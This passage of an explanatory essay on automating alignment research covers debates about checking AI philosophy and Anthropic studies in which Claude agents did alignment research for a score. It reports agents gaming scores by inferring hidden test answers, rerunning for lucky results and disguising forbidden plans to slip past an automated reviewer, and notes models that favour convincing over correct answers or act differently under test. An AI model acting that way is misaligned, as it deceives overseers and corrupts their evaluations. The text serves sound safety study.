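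The cases will also be unfamiliar, because people's intuitions about manipulation come from dealing with parents, teachers and advertisers, none of whom can predict a person's reactions as well as a very advanced AI system could. Carlsmith says the system might be unable to simply ask people, because the situation may be too complicated for them to understand, there may be no time, or the answer may depend on how the system words the question, in which case asking would raise the same problem the system needed help with.

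Philosophical questions may have no correct answers. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, so he writes of "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy. He wants AI systems to extend human concepts in ways that people would endorse on reflection. A reviewer would then have to judge what people would endorse if they thought long enough, but nobody has seen the end of that process, and different people might end up endorsing different things.

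He also warns against exaggerating the importance of philosophy. Nobody needs a subtle theory to see that an AI system shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives. People make philosophical mistakes all the time and mostly survive them, and many hard questions can wait until safe AI systems are available to help. He thinks manipulation may be one of the questions that can't wait, because the systems that help with later alignment research will probably already be able to manipulate the people who work with them, including the reviewers.

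### Wei Dai's doubts about checking philosophy

In a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Wei Dai argues that Carlsmith underestimates the difficulty. Wei Dai has written several posts about metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what makes it good. He traces most of his objections to people's lack of a good explicit understanding of what philosophy is or should be.

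Logicians can state exactly what makes a formal proof valid, so programmers can write software that checks proofs, but nobody can do the same for philosophical arguments. A developer who wants a model to reason well about manipulation can't write a specification of good reasoning to check the model against, but can collect examples and ratings from people. Wei Dai objects that this feedback is slow and expensive, that it lacks a trustworthy ground truth, and that human ratings stop being safe once a superhuman system optimises for them. He also finds the public results of scalable oversight underwhelming so far, and expects it to face special difficulties in philosophy.

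In philosophy, the lack of ground truth is a more serious problem than the lack of a definition. People can often recognise things they can't define, such as a bus in a photograph, so lacking a definition doesn't by itself show that a question is hard to check. If two people disagree about the photograph, somebody can go and look at the street, but in philosophy there is nothing comparable to look at.

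Wei Dai adds that much of human philosophy must be wrong, given how much philosophers disagree, even within a single tradition. A developer could impose one tradition on everybody, have AI systems reproduce the whole range of human views, or look for a compromise, but he finds none of these acceptable. The disagreement shows that many philosophers are mistaken, at least on questions that have answers, but it doesn't rule out improvement, since scientists have disagreed too. However, scientists can point to tests that later theories passed and earlier ones failed, and philosophers have far fewer such tests.

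He also worries that AI systems might overtake people in most fields while their philosophy lags behind or becomes distorted, and that they might still look philosophically competent. He fears it would then be too late to stop. He later noticed one narrow way to avoid this: the systems themselves could recognise that they are bad at philosophy and understand what that implies for strategy. He expects them to lack this competence by default too, but thinks that lack may be somewhat easier to fix.

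The discussion of Carlsmith's 2025 essay raised a more general possibility, that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research. If so, no amount of work on automating alignment research would remove the difference, and people could compensate only by slowing capabilities research. There is no established way to estimate how likely this is, so the developers who worry about it least will tend to go ahead first.

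### Wentworth and the danger of plausible but worthless research

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this weakness in checking could cause a disaster even if no AI system is trying to cause one. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a post from early 2025, quotes him at length. "Slop" is a derogatory term for poor-quality AI-generated material that takes little effort to produce. In Wentworth's scenario, a company builds a system that can greatly speed up research, and its alignment team asks the system how to align a superintelligence. The system produces a proposal that looks fine at first glance. The team has only worked on aligning much weaker systems, and it can't test the proposal on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's life. The team concludes that it has solved the problem, and the company builds the superintelligence.

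Wentworth considers slop a more typical route to catastrophe than scheming, and on that basis he argues against AI control research, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are scheming. Control measures might stop an early system from sabotaging its research, but they wouldn't make bad research good. The passages quoted in the post contain no measurements, so the claim that slop is the more likely danger rests on his judgment about how the technology will develop.

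*Anti-Slop Interventions?* adds some evidence from its author's mathematical work. When the author asked a model to solve a technical problem, the answer often looked plausible but assumed what it was supposed to prove. The author spotted the flaws in early models' proofs at once, was briefly fooled by Claude 3.5, and took even longer to find the flaws in proofs by OpenAI's o1.

The author expected models to fail as a student who can't prove a theorem might, by writing several valid steps and then getting stuck. Instead, the models reached the conclusion by a clever but invalid step. The author isn't sure why, but observes more generally that models seem to strongly favour being convincing over being correct when the two conflict. This is one person's experience with models that developers have long since replaced, so it can't show how often current models do the same. The problem is also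 easiest to deal with in mathematics, because people can ask for a proof that a machine can check, as the author notes, but can't ask for an argument about manipulation in that form.

A critic replied under the post that an AI system that produces slop is just one that doesn't work very well. If its ideas about safety are worthless, its ideas about improving itself should be worthless too, so no superintelligence would appear. The critic also thought it hardly mattered whether early systems produced nonsense or admitted that they didn't know. In the critic's view, aligning a superintelligence is harder than building one, so early systems will probably fail to solve alignment in time, and people will build one anyway.

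The author answered that developers can quickly test the immediate effects of a proposed improvement and discard the ideas that don't work. Slop does its damage when the effects take longer to appear. The author once watched a developer try a new coding tool on a few simple examples and call it magic, then lose enthusiasm over the next few hours. The developer decided that the tool had seemed impressive because its makers had optimised it for the examples people try first. Better tools might impress people for weeks, and an AI researcher might do so for years. This answers the point about self-improvement well, because it explains how the same system could be useful for capabilities and misleading about safety. It also implies that capabilities research will suffer whenever its mistakes take a long time to show.

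The two disagree about the value of an honest "I don't know" because they disagree about how companies behave. The author thinks honest failure would be much better than convincing slop, but concedes that this depends on companies caring about their own AI system's assessment of whether it is safe to proceed.

An agent as able as a good researcher might not detect that its own work is worthless. A model that has learned to predict the writing of mediocre researchers can produce mediocre research without working out what a better researcher would write, and training for approval gives it no reason to look for flaws that its reviewers would miss. The agent can therefore produce slop without deceiving anyone, and tools for detecting deception might find nothing wrong.

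The post's proposed remedy is to make models more coherent, so that they follow reasons instead of rationalising an answer, apply what they know consistently and recognise the limits of their knowledge. The author suggests borrowing ideas from logical induction, a formal theory of reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics, and admits that all of this is conjectural. A more coherent model would probably be more capable in general, and commenters pointed out that the work gains nothing if it speeds up dangerous capabilities as much as safety research.

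### Carlsmith's plan to start with research people can check

Carlsmith agrees that checking is most likely to fail in conceptual research. He proposes to automate empirical alignment research first, do an enormous amount of it, and use the results to get better at checking conceptual research. The plan can work only if people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances they cannot test. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they can. He compares building the MVP to building an AI system that can do physics, which doesn't necessarily require its builders to do much physics. He admits that the safety case for the MVP would still be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine the evidence.

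His standard for success is also more modest than Wei Dai's objections might suggest. The checking only has to be good enough to get work at the level of the best human experts from a system capable of it, even if it doesn't identify the truth about manipulation. Many copies of the system can then do much more of that work.

Carlsmith distinguishes between checking a piece of work and checking the process that produced it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Reviewers also rely on what they know about the writer when they read a colleague's paper, since they often have good reason to think the colleague was trying to do good research. They have less reason to think this about an AI system trained for approval.

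Automated researchers could study how to check both an answer and the process that produced it. To study checking answers, they could write philosophical arguments with subtle flaws, find people who miss the flaws, and see whether those people do better with help from AI. They could also train a model only on text written before a certain date and ask it to forecast later events whose outcomes people already know. To study checking the process, they could train a model on physics problems at one level of difficulty, test it on harder problems that people can still grade, and use the result to estimate how it would do on problems that nobody can grade. Better tools for reading a model's internal activity might show whether it was trying to give a true answer.

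This avoids circularity, because people can check the first experiments without already being good judges of philosophy. The last step still extrapolates from questions with known answers to questions without them. For example, people can only plant flaws they already know how to plant. A method could pass every test on physics, forecasting and narrow philosophical arguments and still fail on manipulation, and nobody would see the failure in the results. More experiments on more varied subjects would make that less likely, so the plan is very useful even if it can't remove the doubt. Carlsmith doesn't assume that AI assistance will be enough. He doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if AI systems debated it in front of them.

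Carlsmith finds some reassurance in commercial incentives. Companies want AI systems that can design products, plan business strategies and find cures for cancer, and to build them they have to evaluate work that a simple score can't measure. He thinks that if they learn to do this in biology, there will be reason for optimism about alignment research too. The difficulty of evaluating such work should also slow the automation of capabilities research.

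But he sees limits to this comfort. Companies might automate AI research long before biology, which would leave little time to use what they learn. They might also train systems on crisp tasks until the systems are generally capable enough to do fuzzy ones, without ever solving the evaluation problem directly. That could require more powerful systems, with a higher risk of scheming. Commercial pressure also seems likely to help least with questions such as manipulation. A company that sells a persuasive assistant may profit if the assistant manipulates customers and may never find out whether it does, whereas a drug company eventually finds out whether its drug works.

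Carlsmith's other reply to doubts about AI doing philosophy distinguishes the ability to do it from the disposition to do it. He expects the ability to come eventually without special effort, because a superintelligence would know how people reason and which extensions of their concepts they would endorse. The hard part is getting the system to reason that way. He sees this as an instance of the general problem of getting good conceptual research from a system capable of it, though he grants that philosophy, and ethics above all, may be an especially hard case.

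If Carlsmith is right, developers may not need an explicit theory of philosophy, because a model could learn to philosophise from examples, as students do. But they would still have to distinguish a model that reasons in ways people would endorse on reflection from one that has learned to write what its reviewers like. Classing slop as a failure of disposition, in this sense, makes it easier to describe but no easier to detect. The ability to philosophise may also arrive too late. Carlsmith grants that people will want it early, in the systems that help with safety research, and that getting it in time may take special data and effort.

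### Missing ideas and missing standards

Some readers thought Carlsmith should drop the three domains and discuss only how easy it is to verify progress. One of them argued that in any field, a few people can see from indirect evidence which ideas are right. In science they can keep gathering evidence until everyone else has to accept it, as geologists did with plate tectonics, but in philosophy they can't, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them rise in the profession and hire others who agree. If so, reviewers can't fix the problem by choosing better experts, because they have no independent way to tell who those are.

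Carlsmith's classification is compatible with this, since experiments and formal methods are among the main things that make progress easy to verify. But verification can be difficult even in empirical research. If a reviewer asks an automated researcher whether a paper has missed an important idea, the reviewer can usually check any idea it names, but can't check a claim that nothing is missing. If it lists eight gaps in a safety assessment and people confirm all eight, they still don't know whether there are more. Capabilities researchers can't be sure they have missed nothing either, but a missed idea usually only slows them down.

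Automating value judgments raises a further problem. To evaluate a model's alignment, somebody has to specify what counts as misaligned behaviour and then test whether the model behaves that way. An agent can do the testing once it has the specification. But if people also want it to improve the specification, they need a standard for telling improvements from mistakes, which is the kind of standard they hoped the agent would provide.

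In the committee example, the agent might propose a new definition on which putting facts in a persuasive order isn't manipulation. This could be a real philosophical insight or a convenient error. The agent manipulated the committee under the old definition but not under the new one, so the reviewers can't use either verdict to choose between the definitions. They could ask a second agent, but they would need a reason to trust its standard.

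The usual answer is to start with a rough standard and improve it with human feedback. People have revised their own moral views in a similar way, without first settling what morality is. This approach can correct errors that somebody notices, but it is much less likely to correct errors that the AI shares with the people giving feedback.

Another answer is that people should look for grounds to trust the agent instead of verifying its judgments. Scientists rely on many results they can't repeat themselves, partly because their colleagues have to answer for mistakes. On this view, an agent could deserve similar trust if it applied imperfect rules sensibly to unexpected cases, behaved predictably, and let people correct it. These properties are useful, especially the last, because some mistakes are discovered late. But an agent can be predictably wrong, and people can correct only the errors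 they recognise. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, which makes these properties harder to confirm. Such trust could reduce how much people have to check, but they would still need a way to recognise a bad value judgment.

### Disagreements about facts and about the burden of proof

Several of these disputes are about facts. Carlsmith expects that people can build an alignment MVP mostly through research they can test, while his critics suspect it will require conceptual advances that people can't test. The two sides also disagree about whether methods that work on checkable questions will carry over to philosophy, and whether AIs will become competent at philosophy as they gain other abilities or well afterward. Researchers can already study part of this, for instance by measuring whether training makes models more convincing faster than it makes them more correct.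 But they can't directly observe whether a method has carried over to questions without known answers, so experiments probably won't settle all of the disagreement.

The rest of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Wei Dai is about who has to prove what. Carlsmith starts from the record of science. He thinks that if people can learn to automate biology, there are grounds for optimism about the similar parts of alignment research, and a pessimist has to explain what makes alignment different. He offers one explanation himself, that humans have a weak record in conceptual research, but treats it as a problem to work on. Wei Dai starts from the lack of any trusted way to check philosophy, and wants to see that the problem is solvable before anyone relies on a solution. A lack of proof that automation will work is not evidence that it will fail, and reviewers may be unable to judge alignment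 research even if no one has proved that it is special.

How much this matters depends on how much time people have. If governments and companies could agree to a long pause, they would have time to study metaphilosophy first, and the main drawback of Wei Dai's standard would be delay. Carlsmith thinks it unwise to count on such a pause. Without one, people who refuse to use automated research until they can check its philosophy may have to face the next AI system with only the research that humans have finished.

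## Experiments in which AI agents did alignment research for a score

Carlsmith's plan starts with research that people can check. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 tried a version that is especially easy to check, in which AI agents worked on alignment problems and an automatic evaluation scored each attempt. In both studies, the agents scored much higher than the human researchers. The agents also found ways to raise their scores without doing the intended research, and some of their ideas failed when the researchers tried them elsewhere.

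### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a capable model when only a less capable one can supply the answers. Burns and colleagues posed this problem in 2023 as a small-scale version of the one people will face if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, with the weak model standing in for the people.

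In the main experiment, the models had to predict which of two chat replies people had preferred. The teacher model had half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the student had four billion. The researchers trained the teacher on examples with correct answers. The teacher then labelled a second set of examples, with some mistakes, and the student learned from those labels without seeing the correct ones. A student can still outperform its teacher, because it has already learned a great deal from earlier training and may need the labels mainly to find out what the task is.

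The measure of success, performance gap recovered, compares the student's accuracy with the teacher's and with a ceiling, which is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct answers.

Performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

As an invented example, suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent. A student that reaches 64.6 per cent has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points between them, so it scores 0.23. A student that reaches 79.4 per cent scores 0.97, and one that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score. The score measures how much of the gap between teacher and ceiling the student closes, not how often it is right, so a student with a perfect score of 1 would still get a fifth of the questions wrong in this example.

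People had found it hard to improve on the simplest approach, training the student on the teacher's labels. Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit, found that students learned usefully from weaker teachers across 21 language datasets, but most of the changes the researchers made to the training didn't help.

### Nine agents and two people

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, such as training only on the labels the teacher was confident about. Their best score was 0.23. The nine agents then started from the researchers' code. Each had an isolated workspace, a forum where it could read the others' findings, and access to a server that scored its predictions. The researchers removed the correct answers from the workspaces and let the agents plan their own work. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents' best method scored 0.97. Their work cost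 about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The two authors tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. If the authors worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. A company may not care about the difference in hours when an agent-hour costs $22. But the scores don't show that an agent has better ideas than a researcher would have in the same time.

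One of the agents' simple methods, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. A stranger method, which scored 0.75, kept only the examples whose labels fitted well with how the student already grouped similar examples internally. Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien", though they could still understand it.

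Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools to examine a model's internal activity. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and made less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps also reduced their progress, apparently because it stopped them from running a small test before committing to a large one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, suggests that agents may be able to make up for a lack of research taste, meaning a sense of which ideas will work, by trying a great many ideas. This seems right for problems where each trial takes few resources and a program can be used to measure success. Without such a program, somebody with taste would have to sort through the ideas.

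### Trying the ideas on other tasks

The researchers next applied two of the agents' ideas to mathematics and coding, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best idea scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but, according to Anthropic, worsened performance on coding. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

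The result on mathematics is the best evidence that the score of 0.97 was not just luck with one dataset. The idea failed on coding because it needed a student that was already fairly good at the task. The researchers could have checked this requirement beforehand, but an agent that had seen only the chat data had no reason to discover it.

A third test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, on data about which chat replies were more helpful. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the model's preferences badly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. Anthropic describes the method in this test as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, not the one that had scored 0.97.

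The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* put the failed trial in its headline. One trial of one idea can't show that the agents' methods generally fail at scale. But a company that wants to use automated research needs methods that work on its own models, and the study's only result on that question was negative.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found several ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, and told the student to pick that answer instead of following the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also learned to recognise which language model had written a solution and used that as a clue to whether it was correct. Some agents retrained the same model from different random starting points and kept the highest-scoring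 result. Others worked out some of the hidden test answers from the scores the server returned.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they changed the set-up to block some of them, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents just used their submissions more carefully.

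Running a program to see whether it works is normally good engineering. It counts as gaming here only because the researchers wanted methods for cases where no such check exists and only a weak teacher's opinion is available. The score didn't reflect that purpose, because it rewarded correct labels however the agent got them.

Testing a method on data from a different source, a common way to check whether it relies on shortcuts, failed here. On mathematics and coding, ideas that exploited patterns in the training data also did well on the separate test data, because the same patterns appeared there. People noticed the problem by looking at what the methods did, and Anthropic reports that the researchers disqualified the gamed entries they detected. Wen and colleagues, who include Jan Leike, add that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would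 have spent inventing them. This supports Leike's premise that evaluating work is easier than producing it, at least for short programs with a measurable result. Wen and colleagues expect that agents trained only for good outcomes will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and they suggest also training agents to make their work easy to follow.

The researchers used the chat data for the main result because it had proved harder to game than the mathematics or coding data. But the agents could also submit as often as they liked on the chat data, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set, as the researchers acknowledge. The 0.97 result is therefore probably somewhat too high, though nobody has measured by how much.

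### Ten alignment failures with public benchmarks

The first study covered one research problem. The second, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered ten kinds of misbehaviour that already had public benchmarks. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents retrained small open models to misbehave less, and each team worked on one failure for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method before seeing any result. A monitoring model checked the code against the rules, and the agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. The rules forbade agents to use benchmark data or copy a stronger model's behaviour.

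Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the new method closed. For example, a method that raised a model's result from 60 to 80 per cent would close half the gap. The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is 63 per cent but the geometric mean is only 43 per cent. An agent had to make progress on every benchmark for its failure to get a combined score above zero.

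| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best valid method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States under pressure what it otherwise treats as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in a misleading wrapper | 67% |
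| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

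One example of this research is the winning agent's method for reducing deception. A small model says the capital of Australia is Canberra when asked neutrally, but it may go along with Sydney if the user offers a tip or plants the error in a passage. The agent trained the model to give its neutral answer under pressure too. To stop the model from learning to contradict everything, the agent added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the planted statement was true, so the model had to learn to correct the false statement and accept the true one. This is competent and rather ingenious research, and people can easily understand what it does.

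### The comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, the study paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Anthropic's team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

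The agents could see a score, make changes and try again about 150 times per failure. The people could not do this, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison. They also note that choosing the best of 150 noisy scores makes the agents' result look better than it is.

The scoring rule also put untested ideas at a disadvantage. A method scored zero if it failed to improve a single benchmark, or if it damaged the model's general abilities too much. On reward hacking and social bias, every human idea scored zero, so the first agent method to score above zero won. On the four failures where a valid human idea scored above zero, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to win. A researcher who could have run an idea once and fixed the obvious problem would probably have done much better.

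Anthropic's announcement makes the difference between the agents and the human researchers look larger than it is. It reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average and the humans 20 per cent, but the agents' figure is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the humans' figure is an average of all their ideas. According to the same announcement, the agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. Both were based on training the model towards its own honest answers.

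The study then compared 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. The researchers point out that this doesn't mean human ideas were useless, because all the agents had first read a survey of published research. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods built on one published technique. The result suggests that agents can do without a person to choose their direction once other people have written down which directions tend to work. They might need more help on a problem with no such literature.

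An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Even if people's ideas were consistently better, a company could afford to have agents produce many mediocre ones, as long as a program could identify which ones worked. The researchers propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

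### How closely the scores tracked behaviour

An agent might score highly by fitting its method to the quirks of the benchmarks, so the researchers kept one benchmark per failure hidden. For all ten failures, the top method from the agents' leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers chose each hidden benchmark to involve the same cause of misbehaviour in a new setting. For example, both the visible and the hidden tests for deception put pressure on the model to lie. The hidden test didn't cover lying because someone instructs the model to.

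They also used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one model invents difficult situations for another and a judge rates the second model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The agents' methods reduced misbehaviour in these audits for almost every failure, including in models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. No one had selected the methods by their audit results, so these improvements, together with the hidden benchmark results, are good evidence that the agents changed how the models behave and did not just raise their scores on familiar tests.

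The score was still an imperfect guide. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a more cautiously worded version of the paper, reports an experiment in which agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection. The winning method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 per cent on a second, and on a third it left the model worse than before training. Much of the progress in the main experiment therefore depended on somebody having assembled several different tests.

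For two failures, deception and prompt injection, the researchers also audited methods from different points on the leaderboard. Lower audit scores are safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, compared with 5.4 after training with a method from the middle of the leaderboard and 5.7 with the winning method. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7 for the untrained model, 2.5 for a middling method and 2.1 for the winner. In both cases, using the winning method instead of the middling one made little or no difference to the audit score. The researchers offer several explanations, including that the small models may already have been about as safe as such training could make them. Four methods per failure are too few to decide between these explanations.

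In a smaller experiment, the benchmark and the audit gave conflicting results. The researchers had agents work on sycophancy under a rule that accepted only unusual ideas. The resulting method scored higher on the benchmark than the ordinary one but did worse in the audit, where it barely beat the untrained model. On power seeking, the unusual method matched the ordinary one's benchmark score and did far better in the audit. These were single runs, but anyone who saw only the benchmark scores would have picked the worse method for sycophancy and had no basis for choosing between the two for power seeking.

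The check on general abilities was also loose. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so the check rejected a method only if a result fell by more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The method that closed 96 per cent of the gap on reward hacking also lowered the score on school mathematics by 10 points. Chen and colleagues describe the methods as "preserving general capability" in the more strongly worded version of their paper. The other version's phrase, "largely preserving", is more accurate.

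The clearest case of a misleading score came from a larger experiment, in which twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The audit provided the score. Because a model can look safer by refusing more requests, the researchers rejected any method that made it refuse harmless ones more often. This check accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. The highest-scoring method, at 48 points, failed the check, and the best method that passed scored less than 22. The rejected method was safer than the accepted one on nine of the ten measures. Without the check, the agents' best result would have been a model that got much of its safety by being less helpful. The check worked because the researchers anticipated the problem, whereas in the first study, by the researchers' own account, people failed to foresee the agents' tricks.

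### A model that helped align a slightly stronger one

Most of these experiments used a strong model to improve a much weaker one. Bowkis and colleagues describe the opposite arrangement, in which Agent N helps to align a more capable Agent N+1. Chen and colleagues tried a form of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic gives its models before release. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general capability.

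The agent could create training data but not new training methods. Its score was the result of the Petri audit on all ten failures together. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap between the early model and a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent of the gap.

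Coming that close with so little data is impressive, but the two numbers aren't quite comparable. The audit was an independent test in the main experiment, but here the agent was trying to improve its audit result and had more than 50 attempts. Production training also has to address many problems besides these ten. Anthropic calls the agent's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but the paper doesn't make that claim. Comparing the number of examples isn't very informative when one procedure was meant to do much less.

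The researchers also did not test whether the agent's improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A company that kept training its model this way could undo them.

The result is encouraging for one step of the programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe. It shows that a model can improve the measured behaviour of a slightly more capable one when it has a score to work towards. Sonnet 5 did not have to judge whether the resulting model was safe to release, or whether the ten failures were the right ones to worry about.

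### Cheating in the second study

The researchers designed the second study to be harder to game than the first. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, so they never handled the test questions, and the computer's access controls blocked them from the hidden benchmark. Afterwards, a monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full.

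It confirmed cheating in 39 of the attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the automated reviewer. These numbers total more than 39 because some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The researchers reported none of the 39 as a winning method.

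This is reassuring about the reported results, but the 2.4 per cent includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. The reviewing model was the same one the agents used, and models from one developer tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not. The agents also weren't trying especially hard to avoid detection. Wen and colleagues gave no comparable rate for the first study, so we can't tell from the two studies how much the new safeguards helped.

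A monitor of this kind checks for broken rules, so it would not flag an agent that followed every rule and, in good faith, improved its scores on benchmarks that did not measure the important problem. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the false confidence such results would create. Neither study could have detected it, because neither had any measure of alignment beyond its own benchmarks and audits.

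### Choosing what to measure

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Good evaluations can take a lot of human work. In the second study, people chose the ten failures, read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark, and kept only benchmarks on which the small model had room to improve but wasn't hopeless.

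Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". But fallible people chose the benchmark, and they may have chosen badly. They could discuss it at leisure and test it against examples in advance, which is an advantage over having to judge thousands of finished papers.

Some failures have no benchmark yet because they are new or were so rare in weaker models that nobody measured them. The researchers suggest training a model to predict, from one generation of AI systems, which failures will appear in the next. Other failures may show up only after an agent has worked for days. Nobody could study these failures by running hundreds of half-hour experiments, so alignment research would lose much of the speed that made these results possible. The researchers expect that alignment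 could then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

In the first study, Anthropic suggests a more ambitious way to move beyond problems that have a score. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, people could use it to train agents to evaluate fuzzier tasks, such as planning a research project. People's imperfect judgments would replace the weak teacher's, and the agents might learn to judge better than people do.

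Performance gap recovered can be calculated only when somebody has the correct answers, because both the student's accuracy and the ceiling depend on them. The chat, mathematics and coding datasets came with answers, which the researchers hid from the agents. Nobody has the correct answer to what an honesty test reveals about a future system, so nobody could calculate the score for that question or see whether the method had worked.

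The kind of mistake the teacher makes also matters. If a teacher mislabels one example in five at random, a capable student may notice the pattern in most of the labels and learn that instead of the mistakes. If the teacher always mislabels the same kind of example, the mistakes are part of the pattern, and a student that learns faithfully will learn them too. People's mistakes on hard-to-supervise tasks are systematic in this way, so success with a small language model as the teacher would count for more if its mistakes resembled people's. Researchers could test this by building teachers with known, consistent biases, but they would still need questions that somebody can already answer.

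Both studies come from Anthropic and its fellowship programme and share some authors. The second also relied on Claude models to do the research, monitor it and conduct the audits. Anthropic has published the code for both, so other groups can repeat most of the work on open models and try it with different judges. They can't repeat the run on the early version of Opus 4.8 without access to that model.

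## Studies of people reviewing AI work

In Anthropic's two studies, a program scored the agents' work. When no program can do this, a person has to judge the work. Several studies since 2024 have looked at how well people do so. The judges ranged from freelancers who had three minutes to experts who had spent months on the same question.

### Training on human approval

Developers usually train a model on human opinion by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained to predict people's ratings provides the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to spot.

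The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and argued for its choice. Several people with no time limit had established the right answer. The judges were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to read the argument, consult the passage and decide whether the model's answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test that came with the problem (34 tests on average).

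For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chat replies. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because reviewers in a pilot usually wrote only two or three simple tests. The table compares the models before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Reviewers' error rate | False-positive rate |
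|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

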